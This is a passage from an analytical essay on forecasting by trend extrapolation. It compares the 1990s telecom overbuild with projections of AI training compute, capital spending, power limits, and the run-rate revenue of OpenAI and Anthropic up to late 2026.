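| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 5.9 billion |

The claim had once been roughly true. Between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, traffic grew about 90-fold, doubling about every 112 days, as the web brought in millions of new users. Growth then returned to about its earlier pace, but people kept extrapolating from the two-year spurt.

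Traffic that doubled every year was still growing very fast, but much too slowly to fill the networks that companies were building. Suppose a company in 1998 expected traffic to double every 100 days and built a network large enough for the next two years. It would have planned for about 157-fold growth. Traffic actually grew about fourfold, so the network would have been 2.5% full after two years. If traffic kept doubling every year, filling the network would have taken over five more years.

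The glut grew worse because several companies built national networks at once, each expecting a large share of the same traffic. New equipment added to it by sending many colours of light through one fibre, which raised the fibre's capacity from about 2.5 billion bits a second in the mid-1990s to 400 billion in a system Lucent announced in 1998. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that companies were using less than 3% of the fibre they had installed in the United States. That figure exaggerates the mistake, because adding spare fibre to an open trench costs little. But the companies had to repay their lenders on time, and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and WorldCom in July, while traffic was still roughly doubling every year.

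Forecasters had good evidence against the claim by the end of 1998. They could also have checked whether it was physically plausible. Doubling every 100 days would have meant that by the end of 2000 each of about 120 million American internet users was moving around 900,000 bits a second, day and night. Most of them had telephone modems that could carry no more than 56,000. AI companies' capital expenditure carries a similar risk, since demand for AI could keep growing exponentially but too slowly to pay for data centres built for faster growth.

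### Which technologies get into the data

Four cases picked because they turned out differently can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The hindcast databases are larger, but they have selection problems too. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on cost and production, which excluded technologies that failed early. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They applied this test to the whole period, so a forecaster partway through couldn't have known which technologies would pass.

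According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, and only a select group has improved exponentially. Picking that group in advance is difficult. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges that *MIT Technology Review* has a poor record of predicting breakthrough technologies.

Farmer and Lafond's sample is also narrower than its 53 technologies suggest, since 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are computing or electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it stops before the oil price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which made many chemicals more expensive to produce. Farmer and Lafond's results barely changed when they removed half the technologies at random, but random removal can't correct a bias shared by the whole sample.

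This matters less for AI than for a newly invented technology. AI has already been improving for years, so a forecaster needs to know how often trends continued in other technologies that had also improved for years.

### How much of this applies to AI

For the cost of a well-defined product such as computer memory, the hindcasts support assuming by default that the recent rate of improvement will continue for about ten years, with a wide error band. Unlike Lindy's law, this approach gives a range for the level the trend will reach as well as a chance that it will end. The range is wide even for short forecasts. Memory chips are a volatile example, with costs that fell by about 36% a year and a K of 0.38. With five years of data on such a product, the 95% band for a forecast three years ahead extends at least a factor of 5 in each direction, while the trend itself would lower the cost by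 only a factor of about 4.

The default is weaker for the quantities in most AI convergence arguments. Training compute, capital expenditure and revenue are totals, like the amount of solar power installed, whereas the hindcasts tested unit costs. Farmer and Lafond suspected from early work that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does. Wind power's growth changed pace abruptly around 1988, and a 1980 forecast that extended nuclear power's growth would have been far too optimistic. The telecom companies also misjudged a quantity, while the cost of carrying data was falling quickly.

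AI trends are also unusually fast. The fastest-improving technology in the sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year, so a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much sequencing each year as the year before. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster improvement also had larger random shocks, so the error band for a trend this fast could be wider still. But no technology in their data improved quickly enough to show whether that pattern holds at this speed.

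None of these studies provides a base rate for phase shifts. They count a break in a trend as an ordinary forecast error, and they track a product's cost, which can fall smoothly while the economy around it changes abruptly. To estimate how often joint growth leads to a phase shift, someone would have to list many past cases in which several linked curves rose together, whether or not an abrupt change followed, and count how often one did. None of the technologies in the hindcasts could do its own research, so even a complete list might contain nothing comparable to AI that designs its successors.

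Extrapolation can be used to forecast when one technology will become as cheap as another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and never got cheaper. On its existing trend, solar would match the rival's cost after about 11 years, and they used error bands to estimate the chance of this happening by any given date. The effect of crossing that threshold is fairly easy to predict, because buyers tend to choose the cheaper source of power. Forecasters still disagree about the effect of crossing a larger threshold, AI that can do its own research.

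## Compute and spending projections checked against outcomes

The best-known projection of growth in AI computing power is old enough to compare with what happened. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of 15 prominent models released between 2012 and 2017. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go.

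OpenAI gave no figure for 2025. It warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this trend would stop soon. According to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman went further and told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

To extend the trend, we need to know where the fitted line stood. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put it at just over a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, so a million of them is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4, still the largest training run known to Epoch AI at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, came out 42 months later, in July 2025. By then the line would have reached

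8.6 × 10²⁵ × 2^(42/3.4) ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁹

operations, about 900 times Grok 4's actual compute. The line passes Grok 4's level in September 2022, almost three years too early. If we start from AlphaGo Zero instead, which was more than 50 times above the line, the projection is about 50,000 times too high.

Brockman's five-year forecast ended in mid-2023, when the trend line reached about 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4, the largest model at the time, used about 2 × 10²⁵, so his forecast was too high by a factor of about 170.

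### Why the slope was so steep

Most of the early growth came from using more chips for longer. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. A few years later, one project used 800 cards for 28 days to search for better network designs. That is about 2,000 times as many card-days, while compute grew about 5,300-fold, so faster chips contributed a factor of only about 2.6. OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. A company can move quickly from a couple of cards to its existing cluster, but it can do so only once, and after that it has to buy more chips.

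Two of the last points in the data, AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaZero, were also unusual. Both came from DeepMind, which used far more compute on board games than anyone else was using on a single model. AlphaGo Zero held the compute record for almost four years.

An outlier at the end of a fitted period tilts the trend line more than an outlier in the middle does. Suppose 15 models are evenly spaced over 5.2 years, and the last two each used 30 times as much compute as the trend among the others implies. Those two models would shorten the fitted doubling time from 4.1 months to 3.4.

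A later data set of 31 models from the same years gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a range from 2.8 to 6.2, so OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months wasn't simply a miscalculation. Extending the data to February 2022 raised the doubling time to 5.7 months. From the end of 2017 to mid-2025, doubling every 3.4 months produces more than 1,600 times as much growth as doubling every 5.7 months.

These researchers think that a group of models with much larger budgets split off from the rest in late 2015. The yearly growth rate of a single line fitted through both groups therefore includes the jump in budgets. After the jump, growth among the largest models slowed from a doubling every 3 months to one every 8.7 months. The 2021 forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* finds that the record doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about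 ten doublings.

The choice of period still matters in newer data. Emberson found a yearly growth factor of 3.3 for AI chips, compared with the 2.5 measured since 2024. Emberson's figure is higher partly because it also covers 2023, when, by Epoch AI's estimate, the computing power added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year.

### Critics who expected a slowdown

Carey argued in July 2018 that the trend would soon become unaffordable. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments, and that the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, the private sector could sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend $200 billion, or 1% of US output, could sustain it for five to six years. Much cheaper specialised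 chips might add another three to four years.

Growth had already slowed by the time Carey wrote. This doesn't contradict his estimates, because they were upper bounds and he said the trend might end sooner. But his cost limits didn't stop the trend. Seven years later, Grok 4's training run cost about $500 million, a fortieth of what he thought a company could afford. A spending ceiling gives the latest date by which growth must slow, but growth can slow much earlier.

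Lohn and Musser had more data. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the trend line had reached 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, but GPT-3 had used only about 3,600. They calculated that a model on the trend line would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later. They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken.

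They expected developers to stop relying mainly on scaling, and this forecast has been less accurate. They considered communication between chips to be arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could split the work among many more chips. One of the largest models of 2021 used 4,480 chips. By 2024, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, the leading training runs used about 100,000 chips, each of them faster. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, so compute grew more than fourfold a year between the two models.

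Epoch AI's 2022 projection was too low, unlike OpenAI's 2018 trend, which was too high. Epoch AI assumed that compute was doubling every six months and would gradually return to the pace of Moore's law, most likely after about eight years. Its central value for the largest model of 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used about six times the central value, well above the top of the range. Epoch AI described these numbers as projections, not as its best guess. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of six is a little over a year of growth, so the projection was still far closer than OpenAI's trend.

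### Fivefold growth, and the exception of GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. This uncertainty compounds, so over five years the ends of the interval give about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold growth. If Grok 4 was on the trend, the largest run should have reached almost 4 × 10²⁷ operations by October 2026. No known run comes close, but this is only weak evidence of a slowdown because developers often keep their training compute secret.

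Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, but OpenAI broke this pattern with GPT-5 in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. It probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in where extra compute helped most. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training) and then refine it on chosen tasks (post-training). Until 2024, pre-training typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending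 $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, training data and time, while Anthropic was ahead in coding. So it probably scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released that. Its total compute for research and development still seems to have grown, since estimated spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A company can therefore use more compute overall even when the compute for one final training run falls.

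The same pattern holds beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have meant 56 times. The models that used the most compute were often not the best ones. Epoch AI's trend therefore describes the largest training runs well but is a poor proxy for the compute used by the most capable models. Convergence arguments that pair this compute trend with a capability curve are partly based on different models.

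Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because developers were scaling up post-training so quickly that it would soon take up much of the budget, and the whole run would then have to grow again. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Grok 4 is still the largest known run, so the prediction remains open.

### Spending, better chips and longer runs

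According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training a leading model is growing 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. The cost figure already reflects longer training runs, since developers pay for the chips for more days. Runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, so spending per day of training must be growing by 3.5/1.4, or 2.5-fold, a year.

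| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute | Can it continue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending per day of training | 2.5-fold | Just over half | Only while spending can outgrow the economy |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | About a quarter | Probably, but in uneven steps |
| Length of the training run | 1.4-fold | About a fifth | Probably not beyond about 2027 |

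(The one-third share for longer runs given earlier covers growth since 2018, before the period of the 1.4-fold estimate.)

Training runs have a natural maximum length. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and algorithms or start later with better ones. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to L · e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates for this calculation are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40 a year, and the best length is 8.6 months.

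On current trends, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced longer runs as a source of growth, compute would then grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best run length, so runs would reach it sooner. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would be less than five months, because waiting for better methods would become worthwhile sooner.

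Chips have improved faster than Lohn and Musser expected. They noted that the price of a computation had been flat since 2017, and in their middle scenario, performance per dollar doubled every four years. Epoch AI finds a doubling every 1.7 years since 2023, though it uses a different measure. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. A forecaster who measured only one of those periods would have got the rate badly wrong.

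### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Suppose that AI spending can't exceed some share of the economy. If spending grows by a factor s each year and the economy by a factor g, the share grows by s/g, so

years left = ln(ceiling/current) / ln(s/g)

where the ceiling and current spending are both in today's money. Carey's calculation was a version of this with no economic growth.

As of their first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). World output is about $120 trillion, so a ceiling of 5% of output would be $6 trillion. If the world economy grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the formula gives ln(6,000/725) / ln(1.77/1.05), or about four years,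 until spending reaches the ceiling. Growth of 77% a year would therefore have to end by around 2030.

The 5% ceiling is an assumption, and the table shows how much depends on it.

| Ceiling as a share of world output | Years left if capex grows 77% a year | Years left if capex grows 40% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2% | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 9.8 |

Doubling the ceiling adds only about 16 months at the current pace. The four companies' planned capex is already about 0.6% of world output. Carey puts peak spending on the Manhattan Project at about 1% of US output and NASA's peak during the Apollo programme at about 0.5%. Governments funded those programmes without expecting a profit, whereas private investment could go further if AI revenue kept growing fast enough to pay for it.

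The $725 billion isn't a precise measure of AI spending either, because it includes warehouses and leaves out many companies that buy AI chips. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that AI capex worldwide was approaching $1 trillion a year. Starting from $1 trillion at the same growth rate shortens the four years to about 3.4. The formula couldn't date the end of the trend if AI made the world economy grow much faster, because the ceiling would rise too. For the spending trend to continue beyond the next several years, the economy would have to speed up within that time.

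Compute would keep growing after capex reached the ceiling. Multiplying capex growth of 1.77-fold a year by a 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives 2.6-fold growth in new computing capacity, close to the 2.5-fold that Epoch AI measures from chip sales. If capex grew only as fast as the economy, new capacity would grow 1.05 × 1.49, or about 1.56-fold, a year. It would double every 19 months instead of every nine, which is far below the earlier trend but still exponential growth.

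Individual AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, which has let them grow faster than the total. If their share was 25% and their compute grew 3.5-fold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it after about four years. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the total, even if their customers wanted more.

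### Power, memory and building time

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered electric power, chip production, data and the latency wall, a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays. It found that power and chips were the tightest limits. The Decoder reports that a training run at one location could probably draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that a run spread over several regions could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts. The chip limit came from advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory chips that keep the processors supplied with data.

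Epoch AI concluded that a developer could probably train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, by the end of the decade. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute, and reaching it by the end of 2030 requires growth of about threefold a year. At fivefold a year, the trend since 2020, the largest run would reach this level in spring 2029. If 2 × 10²⁹ is close to the maximum, that trend can't last until 2030, although slower exponential growth can. The line from 2018, extended forward, had already passed this level by July 2025.

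The latest revision, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* from September 2025, still finds that exponential growth in compute, investment and energy use will likely continue until 2030. According to the paper, the trend could credibly break if investors or regulators change course, if chips or energy run short, or if AI automates much of AI research, which might speed growth up. Epoch AI has also raised its power estimate, forecasting with the electricity research institute EPRI that the largest training runs of 2030 would likely draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

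Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of the two implies that energy efficiency improves by about 43% a year, close to the roughly 40% that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports independently. If training runs also lengthen 1.4-fold a year, training compute at a single site could grow 3.3 × 1.4, or 4.6-fold, a year. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer that wants fivefold growth will have to link several sites.

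Existing hardware could keep training runs on the fivefold trend until spring 2027. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 30% of that peak for 8.6 months, it could complete a training run of about 10²⁸ operations, 20 times as many as Grok 4's. But a company that used the whole site for one run would have no capacity left there for experiments or customers.

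Construction takes longer as sites grow. Epoch AI gives one to two years as typical for a cluster the size of xAI's first Colossus, though xAI finished that one in 122 days. A gigawatt data centre now normally takes about two years. At the current growth rate, the largest site in two years will be almost 11 times larger than today's, so companies have to commit the money for it long before they know how well models trained on today's largest sites will sell.

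The supply of chips may also get harder to expand. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that manufacturers already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for games. They could switch that capacity to AI quickly, much as researchers before 2018 could switch from two cards to a whole cluster. Once that capacity is used up, further growth will depend on new factories.

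### Plans for 2026 and beyond

Companies have raised their spending plans since the $725 billion count. In July 2026 Amazon increased its plan for the year to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. Actual spending has followed so far, and the four companies and Oracle spent $230 billion in the third quarter.

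A company's plan for next year is better evidence than an extrapolated curve, because the company has usually ordered chips and signed contracts. It still isn't an outcome, and plans for single sites can change a great deal. Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. Even that would be below the trend. If the record for a single site doubled every seven months from November 2026, it would reach about 6 million H100s by January 2028, so another site would have to be larger than Hyperion for the trend to hold.

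A completed plan can also be a bad investment. The telecom companies of the 1990s built their networks, but then had too little traffic to pay for them.

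## Revenue growth as evidence, and its limits

AI companies can avoid the telecom companies' mistake only if their revenue grows fast enough to pay for the new data centres. People who make convergence arguments also treat fast revenue growth as evidence that AI is becoming useful enough to transform the economy. Until October 2026, almost all the evidence for that growth was run rates, which companies announced while raising money or insiders leaked to the press.

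OpenAI's finance chief gave the company's revenue figures for 2024 and 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The later figures were leaked. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report on documents for investors, and Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources.

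Anthropic announced several of its own revenue figures, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* recounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure, from a regulatory filing. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and the July figure comes from a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

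| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Who states it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | | OpenAI |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | | OpenAI |
| End of 2025 | | $9 billion | Futurum Group |
| February 2026 | | $14 billion | Anthropic |
| About April 2026 | | $30 billion | Anthropic |
| Late May 2026 | | $47 billion | Anthropic |
| End of July 2026 | | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |
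| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | | Documents for investors |
| 31 October 2026 | | About $81 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | | Anonymous sources |

In late September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's revenue run rate at about $70 billion instead of $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure, $68 billion by CNBC's count, included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, which made it easier to compare with Anthropic's. The change of method added about as much as three months of growth at OpenAI's pace that year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualized to about $68 billion, so counting gross revenue put OpenAI roughly level with Anthropic instead of behind it.

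*Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that sales through cloud companies, which Anthropic records at full price, rose from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. The fees Anthropic pays to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting those fees would lower its half-year revenue of $16.3 billion by about a sixth. This difference matters for comparisons with OpenAI, but it can't explain why revenue was almost 14 times as high as a year earlier.

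The first detailed accounts came in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. According to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), the prospectus reports annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. These are the most reliable figures available for either Anthropic or OpenAI, because US rules require auditors to check the full-year accounts in a prospectus, though not normally the quarterly figures. OpenAI is still private, and it declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

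### One company, many growth rates

Analysts annualise growth over m months by raising the growth factor to the power 12/m. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to tripling in three months (3⁴ = 81). Other time windows give very different rates.

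| Window | Measure | Annualised growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | Run rate | 9-fold |
| January to March 2026 | Run rate | 81-fold |
| Late May to end of July 2026 | Run rate | 7-fold |
| End of July to 31 October 2026 | Run rate | 2.4-fold |
| Third quarter of 2026 against the second | Booked revenue | 4.6-fold |
| Third quarter of 2026 against a year earlier | Booked revenue | 12-fold |

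Annualising two months of growth means raising the growth factor to the sixth power, so a small error in the dates can change the result a lot. If Anthropic had already reached $47 billion in mid-May, its growth to the end of July would be less than fivefold a year instead of sevenfold.

Booked revenue has the opposite problem because it shows changes late. A quarter's revenue covers three months, so most of a surge in March appears in the following quarter. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) gives Anthropic's quarterly growth in 2026 as 132%, then 144%, then 47%. Revenue growth peaked in the second quarter, although the run rate grew fastest in the first.

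Annual totals show a slowdown even later. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's level for the rest of 2026, the company would book about $53 billion for the year, or 11.7 times its 2025 revenue. Its revenue grew 11.9-fold in 2025, so a chart of annual revenue would show an almost constant growth rate even though growth had stopped in October.

OpenAI's growth rate also depends on the period measured. Its revenue run rate grew about 3.4-fold a year from the end of 2025 to the end of September 2026, then didn't grow at all in the next two months. Over the full eleven months, the rate was 2.7-fold a year. November's figure was about 20% below what the company had expected, so OpenAI must have expected roughly $62 billion. Reaching that from $50 billion two months earlier would have required growth of nearly fourfold a year, which suggests that OpenAI had planned for about its usual rate.

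### A trend break without any acceleration

Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He notes that growth in the total would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at the same rate, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was increasing.

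The growth rate of total revenue can rise even when neither part's growth rate does, as in the earlier example of a company with an old and a new product. The table shows this for two imaginary companies.

| Year | Company growing 3-fold | Company growing 10-fold | Total | Growth of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 3.6-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 4.8-fold |
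| 3 | 2,700 | 10,000 | 12,700 | 6.7-fold |

Total revenue grows by the average of the two companies' growth factors, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year. In the first year the slower company starts with 91% of revenue, so the total grows by a factor of 0.91 × 3 + 0.09 × 10, or about 3.6.

This effect is enough to explain Todd's acceleration in 2025. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $6 billion and Anthropic's was about $1 billion. If OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold in 2025 and Anthropic's grew tenfold, the total should have grown between 4.0- and 4.9-fold. Todd's figure of 4.7 is within that range.

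Steady growth rates do not explain early 2026. Starting from $20 billion and $9 billion, the same rates imply annualised growth of 4.5- to 5.4-fold in the first quarter, well below Todd's 8-fold. Anthropic's growth had sped up. Its revenue tripled in three months, while its trend of tenfold growth a year would have produced only a 1.8-fold increase.

That spurt has since faded. The two companies' total reached about $131 billion by the end of October, compared with the $111–125 billion it would have reached at the old rates. Anthropic was almost four months ahead of its tenfold trend in late May but only about six weeks ahead at the end of October.

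Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing close to tenfold a year once it earned most of the revenue, or slow to OpenAI's rate. Anthropic now earns about 60% of the total, and since late May it has grown at a rate of about 3.7-fold a year. So far this suggests that it is slowing to OpenAI's rate, though five months is a short period.

### Plans and forecasts against outcomes

Anthropic has mostly planned for too little growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned capacity for tenfold annual growth but had seen about 80-fold annualised growth in the first quarter (reported by Clubic). In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later quoted, he said Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year, and by the reported run rates it has.

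Fortune (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Actual revenue was $11.56 billion, 6% higher. This kind of forecast is much easier, since two of the quarter's three months were already over.

Longer forecasts have needed large revisions. A leaked Anthropic projection put 2029 revenue at about $150 billion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was aiming for $190–200 billion in 2028.

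Investors also underestimated Anthropic's growth. After its slow third quarter, they cut their forecasts for its year-end run rate to about $74 billion, but it passed that level by 31 October. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up again (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He attributed the slow quarter mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The October figure supports his forecast, but *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes it as a one-month surge. Anthropic cautions in its prospectus that its growth rate "may not be sustainable" (reported in Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026).

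Other forecasters assume that growth slows as companies get larger. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ suggest that at fast-growing software companies, each doubling of revenue cuts the growth rate by a third to a half. A late-2025 projection for OpenAI assumed a similar slowdown.

This rule failed badly for Anthropic at first. Revenue grew by about 840% in 2024 and then doubled about 3.6 times by 2025. Under the rule, growth should have fallen to between 70% and 200% a year, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 1,200% higher than a year earlier.

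The rule does better from a later starting point. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion, after a year of 800% growth. From there, the rule predicts that growth will be 90% to 220% a year by the time the run rate reaches $81 billion. The actual rate between the end of July and the end of October was about 140%. The slowdown that analysts expected may have come, but at more than ten times the revenue they would have predicted.

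Share prices imply a further slowdown. PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 implied revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Reaching that from about $53 billion in 2026 would require growth of 60% to 70% a year.

### Can revenue show that general AI is near?

Critics of revenue extrapolation point to where Anthropic's trend leads. Its run rate rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. Another 300-fold rise would bring it to $9 trillion in 2029, and one more would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion. Anthropic's revenue in 2032 would be 23 times that, and the world economy would have to grow by more than 50% a year to match it.

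The critics say that any growth rate leads to absurd results if it continues long enough. One of their examples is the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's, whose revenue rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. At that pace it would pass current US output in about 60 years, but nobody takes this as evidence that the chain will invent general AI. If revenue could reach such levels only with general AI, a forecaster who assumes it will reach them has already assumed general AI.

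Defenders accept that the trend can't continue to quadrillions, but they need it to hold only until revenue is hard to explain without very general AI. One of them estimates that the world's knowledge work is worth about $35 trillion a year, and that AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it. AI could then replace all knowledge work while earning only about $6 trillion a year. On this view, revenue of $1–3 trillion that was still growing strongly would already be fairly strong evidence of very general AI. The table shows how long OpenAI and Anthropic would take to reach these levels from a combined revenue of $131 billion.

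| Combined revenue | Years at 3-fold growth | Years at 2-fold growth | Years at 1.5-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| $3 trillion | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| $6 trillion | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 |

This version of the argument needs far less extrapolation. Combined revenue has at least tripled each year since the start of 2024. Under the median version of Lindy's law, such a trend has a 60% chance of lasting until revenue reaches $1 trillion and a 45% chance of lasting until it reaches $6 trillion. These estimates don't account for the recent news from OpenAI, which should lower them.

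The two sides also disagree about the thresholds. By one defender's own estimate, the internet and smartphones each brought their leading companies roughly $1 trillion a year, so AI could probably earn that much without being general. The $6 trillion threshold depends on the guess that AI is worth six times its price. If it is worth only twice its price, AI that earned $6 trillion would be doing about a third of the world's knowledge work, and specialised systems might be able to do that much.

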